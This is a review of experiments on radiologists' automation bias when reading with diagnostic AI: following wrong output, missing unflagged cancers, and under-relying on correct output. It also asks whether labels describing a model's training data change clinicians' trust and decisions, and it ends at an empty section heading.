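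A team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan came closer to isolating the errors that wrong AI output causes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI program, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of its suggestions by one category. In half of the altered readings, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before answering, and they followed it 36.1% of the time. In the other half they answered first, and in 33.9% of readings they then changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The AI clearly caused those errors, since the radiologists had already read the cases correctly.

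Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, advises trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* to form their own reading before they open the AI output. His results give that advice little support. Readers followed wrong AI output at almost the same rate whether they saw it before or after forming their own reading, and the rate for those who saw it first probably includes some cases they would have got wrong without it.

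### Disease that the AI does not flag

When an AI underdiagnoses patients from a group that was scarce in its training data, the radiologist sees a false "no finding", so the experiments most relevant to a training-population label are those in which the AI missed disease. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, which came into use decades ago, marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, compared readers who had CAD output with others who did not. When CAD had left a cancer unmarked, 21% of the readers with CAD reported cancer, compared with 46% of those without it. Because these were different people, some of the gap may reflect differences in skill. Pesapane notes that American hospitals adopted CAD on a large scale, but that later studies of hundreds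 of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He attributes this partly to how radiologists read alongside it.

To avoid comparing different readers, a chest X-ray experiment gave five radiologists the same 90 images four times, at least a month apart. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers invented the AI results, including 12 wrong ones that labeled four patients with cancer as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. They also varied whether the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and whether a box marked the suspicious area on images that the AI labeled abnormal.

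| Session | Cancers missed, of those the AI called normal | Healthy patients sent for CT, of those the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the result significantly reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. A plausible reason is that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI when the file will show that they did. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that a feeling of accountability can reduce automation bias. The deletion result complicates this suggestion, because a permanent record of disagreement with the AI seems to have increased the bias, though accountability for the decision itself may still reduce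 it.

Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers with the AI's boxes (20.7%, down from 33.0%), even though the AI drew no box on the cancers it missed. The boxes may have saved effort on flagged images and left more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also explain the improvement. The drop amounts to only two or three readings, because five radiologists reading four cancers make 20 readings per session.

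Before each session with AI, the radiologists were told, correctly, that the program's AUC was above 0.85. They still followed many of its errors. No AI session omitted the statement, so the experiment cannot show whether it made them more or less cautious.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI program's real errors and tracked the readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The program did not flag 14 of the cancers. For those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, a drop similar to the one assumed in the worked example about cancers.

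The readers also paused their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to reduced search. However, the pause rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

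On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the program had wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the prompts to 39% with them, so they raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, whose three prompts carried scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers about a shadow that had worried them. Alternatively, they may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the program flagged correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

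A larger experiment with a program from the same company, Lunit, had a similar combination of results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each case and discussed any suspicion, first without AI and six weeks later with it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
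|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists moved towards the program's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net increase of 23 missed cancers. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Correct decisions therefore rose from 562 to 610, which would be a clear improvement if all errors counted equally.

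The radiologists were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a distorted tissue pattern, than when they were obvious, such as small calcium deposits. One reader reversed 41% of the positive readings made without AI, the two who shared the other reader's role reversed 21%, and most of the reversals were correct.

### False alarms and experience

Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against missed disease. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had wrongly flagged harmless variations. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false flags. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced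 readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

An experienced reader can check a flagged spot and recognise a harmless variation, but when the AI fails to flag disease, she has to search the whole image for it. This would explain why Taib and colleagues' experienced readers coped with false prompts but missed many unmarked cancers. The evidence is thin, since the aneurysm experiment had few readers at each level of experience. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced readers also did badly when the AI gave wrong categories, which are harder to check against one spot on the image. If the pattern holds, though, senior radiologists may need a warning about missed disease almost as much as junior radiologists do.

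### Opinions of the AI and use of its advice

A label might work by lowering a radiologist's opinion of the AI, but a lower opinion doesn't always change her decisions. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Do as AI say* (2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

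Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its supposed source had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. The other physicians were less accurate overall and did not rate AI advice significantly lower.

A training-data label gives more information than the words "from an AI", so it could have a different effect. But a label might make radiologists more sceptical while they still accept the same errors, and measuring only trust would not reveal this.

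Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, and 28.3% were right both times. Both figures are close to the 25% expected if every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of bad advice. Two cases per person are too few to identify the radiologists who most need a warning.

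In the experiment, bad advice was especially harmful in two cases where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss it even without AI. The 19-year-old woman's faint shadow is also behind her heart. The physicians were less confident when they were wrong, so some may have had doubts that a well-timed warning could have strengthened.

### Correct output that radiologists reject

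Readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study also made the opposite error, rejecting the suggested category about a fifth of the time when it was right.

The Collab-CXR experiments, in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, mainly concern under-reliance on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their assessments, but seeing the AI predictions did not consistently do so. Compared with an ideal reader who combines her own evidence with the AI's according to the rules of probability, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

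In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied how the effects of AI differed among 140 of the project's radiologists. AI helped some and harmed others. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Errors in the AI's predictions did worsen the radiologists' performance. Dratsch and colleagues' table, by contrast, shows a steady effect of experience, but its very experienced group had only five members. The larger sample therefore deserves more weight on this point, though the tasks differed.

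Some radiologists are more skeptical of AI than of their colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion that came from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

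Sánchez describes a trial outside radiology in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have rejected good answers or asked it poor questions.

### How one reader can make both errors

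A radiologist can rely on an AI too little for most patients and too much for a few. Suppose she looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and specificity then reports "no finding". Healthy patients get that result nine times as often as ill ones (90% against 10%), so if the AI's errors are independent of hers, she should lower her estimate to 10%. In an under-represented group where specificity is still 90% but sensitivity is only 70%, healthy patients get the result three times as often as ill ones (90% against 30%), so she should lower her estimate only to 25%.

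If she lowers her estimate to 18% for every patient, she gives the AI too little weight in general and too much for patients in the under-represented group.

| | Most patients | Under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate after "no finding" | 10% | 25% |
| Radiologist's usual estimate | 18% | 18% |
| After a label that lowers her trust in general | 30% | 30% |
| After a label that she applies only to the group | 18% | 25% |

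A label that only lowers trust makes the radiologist's estimate for most patients much worse, from 8 points too high to 20 points too high. It improves her estimate for the group only slightly, from 7 points too low to 5 points too high. She would order more scans for healthy people in both sets of patients. A label that she applies only to the group corrects her estimate for them and doesn't change her estimate for other patients. It should also have little effect on how she treats a flag. The AI's specificity is the same for both, so the chance of disease after a flag is similar, at 90% for most patients and 87.5% for the group.

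As in the earlier cancer example, the AI helps the radiologist less if they both tend to miss the same faint tumours. A result of "no finding" is then least informative in the cases where she is most unsure, and should lower her estimate by less than the figures above. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment didn't allow for this overlap, which would lead them to rely on the AI too much. They also tended to give the AI too little weight, which has the opposite effect. The larger of these two errors can therefore differ between images, so a general instruction to trust the AI more or less cannot correct both.

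### How far the figures apply to clinical practice

The experiments include far more AI errors than a working program would make. In Dratsch and colleagues' test set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in Taib and colleagues' set the program was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Sánchez concludes that the Dratsch experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it would mislead them in routine screening. The real effect could be smaller or larger. Readers may grow suspicious when they notice frequent errors and may more easily miss errors that occur only once in hundreds of cases. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser warns that radiologists used to good performance may overlook a change after a software update.

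A high error rate in an experiment would also favour a crude label that merely discourages readers from using the AI. Suppose that a label makes readers reject an extra 10% of AI output, whether right or wrong. In 1,000 cases with 300 AI errors, they would reject 30 more errors and 70 more correct outputs. With 30 AI errors, they would reject only 3 more errors and 97 more correct outputs. The label could therefore look tolerable in the experiment but do harm in a clinic with fewer AI errors.

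Most of these experiments also use enriched case sets, which contain far more disease than a clinic would see. When screening radiologists originally read Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammograms, between 2010 and 2013, they found 61% of the cancers with a specificity of 98%. The radiologists in the experiment, reading the same images without AI, found 81% with a specificity of 67%. The researchers think the experiment's radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to suspect it more readily. These radiologists also lacked the earlier images and information about symptoms that the original readers had. The AI program's threshold was set for ordinary screening, so part of the sensitivity lost when they used it may be a return towards normal practice after an unusually vigilant first session.

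The same problem affects results that favour the AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. In an editorial described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe called the improvement "modest" and asked for tests at the cancer rate found in real screening, perhaps 0.4% of women.

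Reader studies also have no consequences for patients, and readers using a simulated program can't learn how a real one behaves over months. A Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided these limits by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Radiologists in the trial may still have followed some wrong output, but the gains in detection outweighed any losses from doing so. However, a group on which the AI did badly could have fared worse without much changing the average for all the women.

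The choice of cases with wrong AI output affects how much a label could appear to help. In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers falsified results on cancers that radiologists almost never missed alone, so the wrong output could greatly reduce detection. Real programs may fail on images that are difficult for people too. Of the cancers the program missed, Taib and colleagues' readers found 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a warning that only restored their unaided performance would raise detection by 32 percentage points. In Alberdi and colleagues' older experiment, it would raise detection by 25 points. Such a warning would not recover the cancers that readers also missed without AI.

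## Experiments that showed users the training data

It is not known whether describing the training population to radiologists would stop them from accepting wrong AI output. Six searches for an experiment on this, two each of PubMed, the preprint server arXiv and the general web, found none, although a longer search might. In the closest study, physicians received information about the AI's training population while choosing cancer treatments. On average, they rated the AI as less reliable when its training data did not include patients similar to the one being treated, but few changed their decisions. The other studies tested members of the public and mainly measured trust or perceived fairness.

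### Physicians choosing a cancer treatment

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The patients were all versions of the same 62-year-old man, but differed in fitness, genetic risk, and whether they had kidney disease or chronic lung disease. Half of the physicians were trainees in internal medicine, and the other half were specialists in blood diseases and cancer, most of them also still in training.

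The physicians made each decision in steps:

1. They saw the results of a clinical trial, in which patients on red always survived longer without their cancer progressing and side effects were similar.
2. They saw an AI model's predictions for the individual patient, which sometimes contradicted the trial.
3. They read whether the model's training data represented this patient well, together with figures for the model's performance on patients from other institutions.

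At every step, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. From the second step on, they also rated how reliable the model's predictions were. Hussain and colleagues simulated both the trial and the model, so no physician could know either by reputation.

The model's training data included no patients with kidney disease, and four of the 12 patients had it. For those four, the average reliability rating fell from 5.8 to 4.4 when the physicians learned this. For the other eight, who were well represented in the data, it rose from 6.0 to 6.8. Average confidence in the chosen treatment fell from 6.8 to 5.6 for the four patients and rose from 6.3 to 7.0 for the eight.

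Treatment choices changed much less. After reading the statement, physicians switched treatment in 25 of 128 decisions (20%) about the unrepresented patients and in 15 of 256 (6%) about the others. The table shows the choices for the four unrepresented patients.

| Model's predictions | Chose red with trial results only | Chose red with predictions added | Chose red after the statement | Reliability rating before and after the statement |
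|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red better for survival, similar side effects | 27 of 32 | 29 | 24 | 6.0, then 4.4 |
| Red better for survival, more side effects with blue | 21 | 28 | 22 | 6.0, then 4.5 |
| Red no better for survival, similar side effects | 25 | 2 | 3 | 5.6, then 4.8 |
| Red no better for survival, more side effects with blue | 21 | 27 | 18 | 5.5, then 3.9 |

The third row is the clearest test because the trial favoured red and the physicians thought the model's predictions favoured blue, so anyone who stopped believing the model had a reason to return to red. The predictions had moved 23 physicians from red to blue. Telling physicians that the model had learned from no similar patients raised the number choosing red only from 2 to 3.

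Another patient in the study had the same predictions and differed only in having no kidney disease, so the training data represented him well. After the statement, 27 of the 32 physicians chose blue for him, compared with 29 for the unrepresented patient. They rated the model's reliability 6.5 for him and 4.8 for the unrepresented patient, but followed it at least as often for the latter. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists similarly rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but were no less likely to follow it.

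Physicians were more willing to disregard the predictions about side effects. In the second row, seven physicians had moved to red because of these predictions, and six moved back after the statement. Hussain and colleagues found that physicians put survival before side effects, so they may have been unwilling to disregard a survival prediction even when they doubted it. Radiologists with the same attitude would find it hard to dismiss a doubtful flag for cancer, but might find it easier to question a doubtful "no finding".

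All four unrepresented patients were also too frail to have qualified for the trial, so physicians who lost trust in the model had no better evidence to use. A radiologist usually has better evidence because she can look at the image again, so she might change her decision more often than these physicians did.

The order of the steps may also have weakened the statement's effect. Physicians had chosen a treatment based on the predictions before they learned about the training data, and people tend to stay with an answer they have given. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that early framing can set how users think about a system later. A label might have had more effect if the physicians had read it before the predictions, and Hussain and colleagues suggest that designers consider this order.

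### Performance figures next to the warning

The statement about the training data appeared alongside impressive performance figures. The side-effect models had an average AUC of 0.92 on the outside patients, and the survival models scored 0.91 on a similar scale. These figures covered all those patients together and did not show how well the models did for people with kidney disease, but a physician could still see them as a reason to discount the warning. The researchers interviewed six physicians afterwards. One called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance", and another reasoned in the same way.

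The effect of the training-data statement therefore can't be separated from that of the figures. For the well-represented patients, both were favorable, and either could have raised the ratings. For the unrepresented patients, the figures probably weakened the warning. A real label would have the same problem if it gave an overall AUC beside a list of who was in the training data.

At the end of the study, the physicians rated how much the training-data statement had influenced their decisions or confidence. The average rating was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for the performance figures. The question did not separate decisions from confidence, but judging by the physicians' choices, the statement mostly influenced their confidence.

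In the interviews, each of the six physicians worked through the third patient in the table again while explaining their thinking to a researcher. All six chose blue after seeing the predictions, and four returned to red when they learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients. In the main experiment, only 3 of 32 changed their choice at that point, in either direction. Hussain and colleagues suggest that being observed affected the physicians. Having to state their reasons may also have made them use information they would otherwise have read and ignored. Six volunteers are too few to determine why the results differed.

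Even among these six, ratings and choices did not always change in the same direction. Three lowered their reliability rating, one kept it the same and two raised it. One of the two who raised it still abandoned the model's treatment.

### What the treatment study leaves open

Hussain and colleagues did not define a correct treatment for any patient, so the study can show whether the statement changed decisions but not whether it improved them. Physicians who kept following the model may have been over-relying on it, or the model may have been right about patients outside its training data. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the changes in treatment at this step was statistically significant, although three of the four drops in rated reliability were.

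The physicians also read a statement of whether their patient resembled the training patients. With a label that lists only ages and sexes, they would have to judge this themselves, as Hussain and colleagues acknowledge clinicians would in practice. The share of changed decisions would probably be smaller with an ordinary label.

The share of changed decisions is not enough to judge a label by, as a rough calculation shows. The difference between the two groups of patients was about 14 percentage points (20% minus 6%). Take the earlier example of 1,000 young patients, of whom a model clears 70 who are ill and 640 who are healthy. If a label led the radiologist to override 14% of these "no finding" results at random, she would catch disease in about 10 patients and raise false alarms for about 90. Her own reading of the images should make her overrides better than random, but the label only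 makes her more likely to override in general.

Telling physicians how the model had performed in a test had a similar effect to telling them about its training data. In an extra step for one well-represented patient, physicians learned that the model had failed to reproduce the trial's results on a matched group of real-world patients (this check was also simulated). The average reliability rating fell from 6.8 to 5.1, but the number choosing red fell only from 27 to 26. The trial and the model both favoured red for this patient, so physicians who rejected the model could still choose red because of the trial. Their stable choices are therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, unlike those in the case where the trial and the model disagreed.

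When asked to describe this check in their own words, 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure or wrong, even though their ratings had just changed in response to it. The researchers did not ask a similar question about the training data. A physician can understand that a model was not trained on data from patients like hers without knowing how often it will be wrong about them, and none of the study's measures would detect this.

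### Balanced and flawed datasets

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, gave lay users much fuller descriptions of training data. They adapted the datasheet, a document designed for people who build models, into questions and answers under five headings: how the data were collected, who was in them, what uses they suited, what problems they had, and general information.

Before the main study, Anik and Bunt showed an early version to 17 people in interviews. All were interested in knowing more about training data, and 16 thought the information could affect their trust. Nine had not known that AI systems could be unfair. One assumed that a computer program must be fair because computers are accurate. Someone who believes this would have little reason to look for a gap in the training data unless prompted.

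In the main study, 27 participants read descriptions of four imaginary systems. Two systems, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, had obviously flawed data, with small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems. The other two, one that assessed university applications and one that recognised speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data.

| Median rating | Balanced data | Flawed data | Midpoint of the scale |
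|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 | 24 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 | 16 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Participants trusted the system less when the description showed flawed training data than when it showed balanced data, and the differences were statistically significant. Even with flawed data, median trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

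Another weakness of the comparison is that the flawed data always belonged to the bail and facial-expression systems, and the balanced data to the other two. People might trust a program that recommends bail decisions less than one that recognises voices, regardless of the training data. Anik and Bunt had no group that judged the systems without a description of the data, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the type of system.

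The interviews give better evidence that the content mattered. Of the 27 participants, 22 said the content of the descriptions affected their trust, and 18 named demographics as the most influential part. Twelve said the demographic charts helped them see possible biases. One reasoned that a model trained mostly on Canadian applicants would favour Canadians. Two participants with machine learning experience looked for their own group in the figures to judge whether the system would work for them, much as a radiologist would have to do for a patient.

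Participants also drew conclusions from details that provide little information about errors. One, who had imagined a sophisticated algorithm processing the data, lost trust on learning that people recruited online had processed some of it. Another thought sample size mattered most and would consider the demographics only if the sample was large. A radiologist who reasoned this way might be reassured by the more than 370,000 images in MIMIC-CXR before learning that 2.2% came from patients aged 20 or younger.

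Experience with machine learning made no significant difference to any ratings. The three groups had only eight to ten members each, so the study could have missed a real difference. Some experts doubted that ordinary users would understand the descriptions, while nearly all the non-experts found them easy to follow. The study didn't test whether participants understood the descriptions, since nobody had to predict where a system would fail.

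Participants in Anik and Bunt's study did not have to use a system's output, and Anik and Bunt name the lack of behavioural data as a key limitation. They measured trust and perceived bias, and the treatment study shows that such ratings may be a poor guide to decisions.

### Training images whose bias people missed

Anik and Bunt gave participants charts and a list of known problems that described imbalances in the training data. People often miss an imbalance when they have to spot it themselves in the training examples. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Sundar and Jang, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, that used a prototype AI system for recognising emotions from faces. Different participants saw different versions of the system and its training images.

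In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A model trained on such images can learn to use race as a sign of emotion, much as a chest X-ray model can learn to use a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. In the second experiment, one racial group was missing, so that participants might see only white faces in both categories. The third compared five sets of images:

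- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- a set in which race and emotion were unrelated

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias. Sundar said that people failed to recognise the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

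Participants did notice bias when they saw the system perform worse for one group, for example when it classified white people's expressions correctly and Black people's wrongly. Chen said that people who see such errors ignore the training data and judge the system by its results. A plausible reason is that the errors are direct evidence of unequal treatment. To find the same problem in the training images, a participant has to notice a pattern across many faces, realise that a model could learn it, and predict the resulting errors. Sundar added that people often trust AI to be neutral.

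Ignoring the composition of the training data can be reasonable once users can see a model's performance. For chest X-ray models, the share of women in the training data can be a poor guide to which sex a model serves worse, and measured errors are usually more informative. But visible errors are persuasive even when there are too few cases to compare groups. If a model misses 30% of cancers in one group and 10% in another, a user who sees three cancers from each group has about a 34% chance of seeing no misses in the first (0.7³) and about a 27% chance of seeing at least one in the second (1 − 0.9³).

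The third experiment included equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to perceive racial bias, mostly when Black faces represented the unhappy emotions. They may have paid closer attention because the data portrayed their own group badly. They seem to have been less likely to notice when the data included no Black faces, which is closer to the kind of gap a medical label would report.

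Patients whom a medical model serves badly rarely see its label, though they have a personal reason to look for their own group in its figures. A radiologist who reads the label may belong to the same group, but she has no such reason because her own health does not depend on the model's output.

These experiments tested whether people could recognise bias from images, so they do not show that a written statement would fail. Readers told that "the training data contained no Black patients" would not need to spot the pattern, though they would still have to work out what the gap meant for the model's errors. The results are evidence against expecting users to infer a model's weaknesses from examples of its training data.

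### Trust in the act of disclosure

A label could also raise trust simply because it exists. Five of Anik and Bunt's 27 participants trusted the systems more because someone had published the information at all, which they took as a sign that the organisation was trying to be open. One physician interviewed by Hussain and colleagues likewise said that the warning about the training data gave more confidence "because it's being honest about it". However, this physician's reliability rating stayed at 9 out of 10, and their confidence in the treatment fell from 9 to 8.

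Radiologists can reasonably trust an AI program more when its developer publishes the training data. Suppose that half of all programs are good, and that developers publish the training data for 80% of good programs and 40% of poor ones. A program with published data then has a 67% chance of being good. If a law required every developer to publish, that chance would fall to 50%. Radiologists who had learned to associate published data with quality might still trust these programs more than the new odds justified.

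An increase in trust can be justified for the program as a whole but wrong for a particular patient. Suppose that openness about the training data raises a radiologist's trust by five points for every patient, and that reading that the data included few young patients lowers it by three points for young patients. Her trust would still rise by two points for the 19-year-old in the opening example, even though the label included a warning about young patients. She would notice the shortage and could describe it correctly, yet she would be more likely to accept a false "no finding" than before she read the label.

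The size of this effect is unknown. In the treatment study, reliability ratings fell for all four unrepresented patients, so openness did not outweigh the bad news. The warning was unusually clear because it concerned the patient the physicians were treating. A general table of demographics might seem just as open without giving as clear a warning. Most of Anik and Bunt's participants did judge the content, and one remarked that being honest about a system's specifications does not make them good.

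Favorable information about training data also raises trust among patients. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which 3,000 US adults chose between hypothetical medical visits that used AI.

The visits in that survey varied in data quality, performance, governance and clinician oversight, so the researchers could estimate how much each mattered. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, reports that higher performance had the strongest association with trust and choice, and that disclosure of representative training data was also associated with higher trust. Respondents were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that included a clinician, according to the trade report *patient trust in medical ai*. They may have expected the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, which a label is meant to help clinicians do.

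Other kinds of reassuring information have a similar effect. Zhu et al. (2026) found that patients valued information about a device's performance, its regulatory status and the provider's oversight, while details of data privacy and safety management influenced them less. In both surveys, people answered questions about trust and choice but did not have to detect a wrong diagnosis. A developer could raise scores on such measures by publishing favourable facts, without helping anyone recognise an error.

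### Whether the lay results apply to radiologists

Unlike lay participants, radiologists know how common diseases are among their patients, so they can make better use of a label that gives disease frequency in the training data. Suppose a label states that 34% of the training images showed pneumonia, as at Mount Sinai in Zech and colleagues' study. A radiologist at a hospital where the figure is 1% could conclude that the model had learned from much sicker patients and that many of its flags would probably be false. The radiologist could not make this comparison if the label listed only ages and sexes.

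Knowing how common disease is at different ages could also keep a radiologist from overreacting to a shortage of young patients in the training data. Because serious disease is uncommon in 19-year-olds, she can still expect most "no finding" results for them to be right. Lay participants who read that a group is scarce in the data don't know how common disease is in that group, so they can't weigh that against the warning.

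Clinical knowledge was not enough in the treatment study, however. Its physicians treated real patients, and half were specialists in the disease or training to be. They rated their comfort with machine learning at only 2.2 out of 5, and one interviewee said that people in medicine have no training in its particular problems. Knowing the patients helps a physician judge how likely disease is, but not how a model behaves on patients missing from its training data. Radiologists who use AI every day may understand this better, but no experiment has tested them.

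Radiologists also lack the evidence that persuaded lay users most, which was errors they could see immediately. Anyone can see that a system has labelled a smiling face as sad. A radiologist may not learn that the AI missed a tumour until months later, or may never learn it if the patient goes to another hospital. She would therefore learn more from experience about false alarms, many of which she can recognise at once, than about missed disease. She would also learn slowly, because a miss rate is hard to estimate from a few cases.

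A label could supply some of this evidence by stating measured error rates for each group. Performance was the most influential factor in the survey of US adults, who only read about it, so a written figure can affect trust too. The survey doesn't show whether such a figure would affect a radiologist's decision about a single image, and physicians in the treatment study rarely changed their choice even after the model failed a test.

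Radiologists may also read training-data information less closely than Anik and Bunt's participants, who spent an average of 31 minutes on four descriptions and their questionnaires because the researchers had asked them to. Eleven of the 27 participants said that the importance of a system would affect how carefully they read. Radiologists do important work and appear to want the information. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 74.4% of Swedish breast radiologists wished to know about a system's development, such as its training data. But a radiologist would see the same label with every patient and might stop reading it within days, which a single-session study cannot measure.

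Lay participants judged whole systems, while a radiologist judges one output at a time and has her own view of the image. She does not need a training-data label to override "no finding" when she sees obvious disease, and the label gives her no particular place to look when she sees nothing. It is most likely to matter when she has a doubt that she could either report or dismiss, as with the faint shadow behind the young woman's heart. None of these experiments included such an image. The closest case is the myeloma patient, who was unlike anyone in the trial or the model's training data. The trial and the model favoured different treatments for him, and 29 of 32 physicians chose the one the model favoured.

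## Experiments that told users where or why an automated aid fails

Radiologists who read "few patients over 80 in training" on a label still have to work out whether the model errs more on older patients, and in which direction. In other experiments, researchers told users where an automated aid failed, or why. These warnings sometimes improved decisions, most clearly when they named a particular mistake and appeared next to the relevant case. Many of the participants were students or online workers doing tasks such as spotting soldiers or naming birds, so the results are only indirect evidence about radiologists.

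### Reasons for errors, and how often they happen

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

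"Few patients over 80 in training" is also a reason an aid might err. When physicians in the myeloma experiment read a similar statement, they rated the model as less reliable, which seems the opposite result. This may be because the students had already seen the aid fail, and knowing the reason made its mistakes less alarming, while the physicians had seen no mistakes. Radiologists who use a program every day are more like the students, because they regularly see false alarms. A label could reassure them that the false alarms have a known cause, and so increase their reliance on the program for all patients.

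An aid's error rate is more definite than a reason for its errors. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian military research on systems that help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A target that does not reply may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed, so silence is ambiguous, like "no finding". Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 2% of the friends' transponders fail, one of the 51 people who do not reply is a friend. If 20% fail, 10 of the 60 who do not reply are friends. A soldier who knows the failure rate can judge how much more evidence to look for before firing.

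In one of the project's experiments, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated information about its reliability rather than showing it separately. They also told targets apart better when the display represented reliability with a graphic that visibly degraded. A datasheet filed with a hospital's purchase documents is almost entirely separate from the AI output.

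An aid may be reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, call this context-related reliability. If an imaging model did worse on X-rays from portable machines, a single overall figure would overstate its reliability on those X-rays and understate it on others.

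### Accuracy for each kind of case

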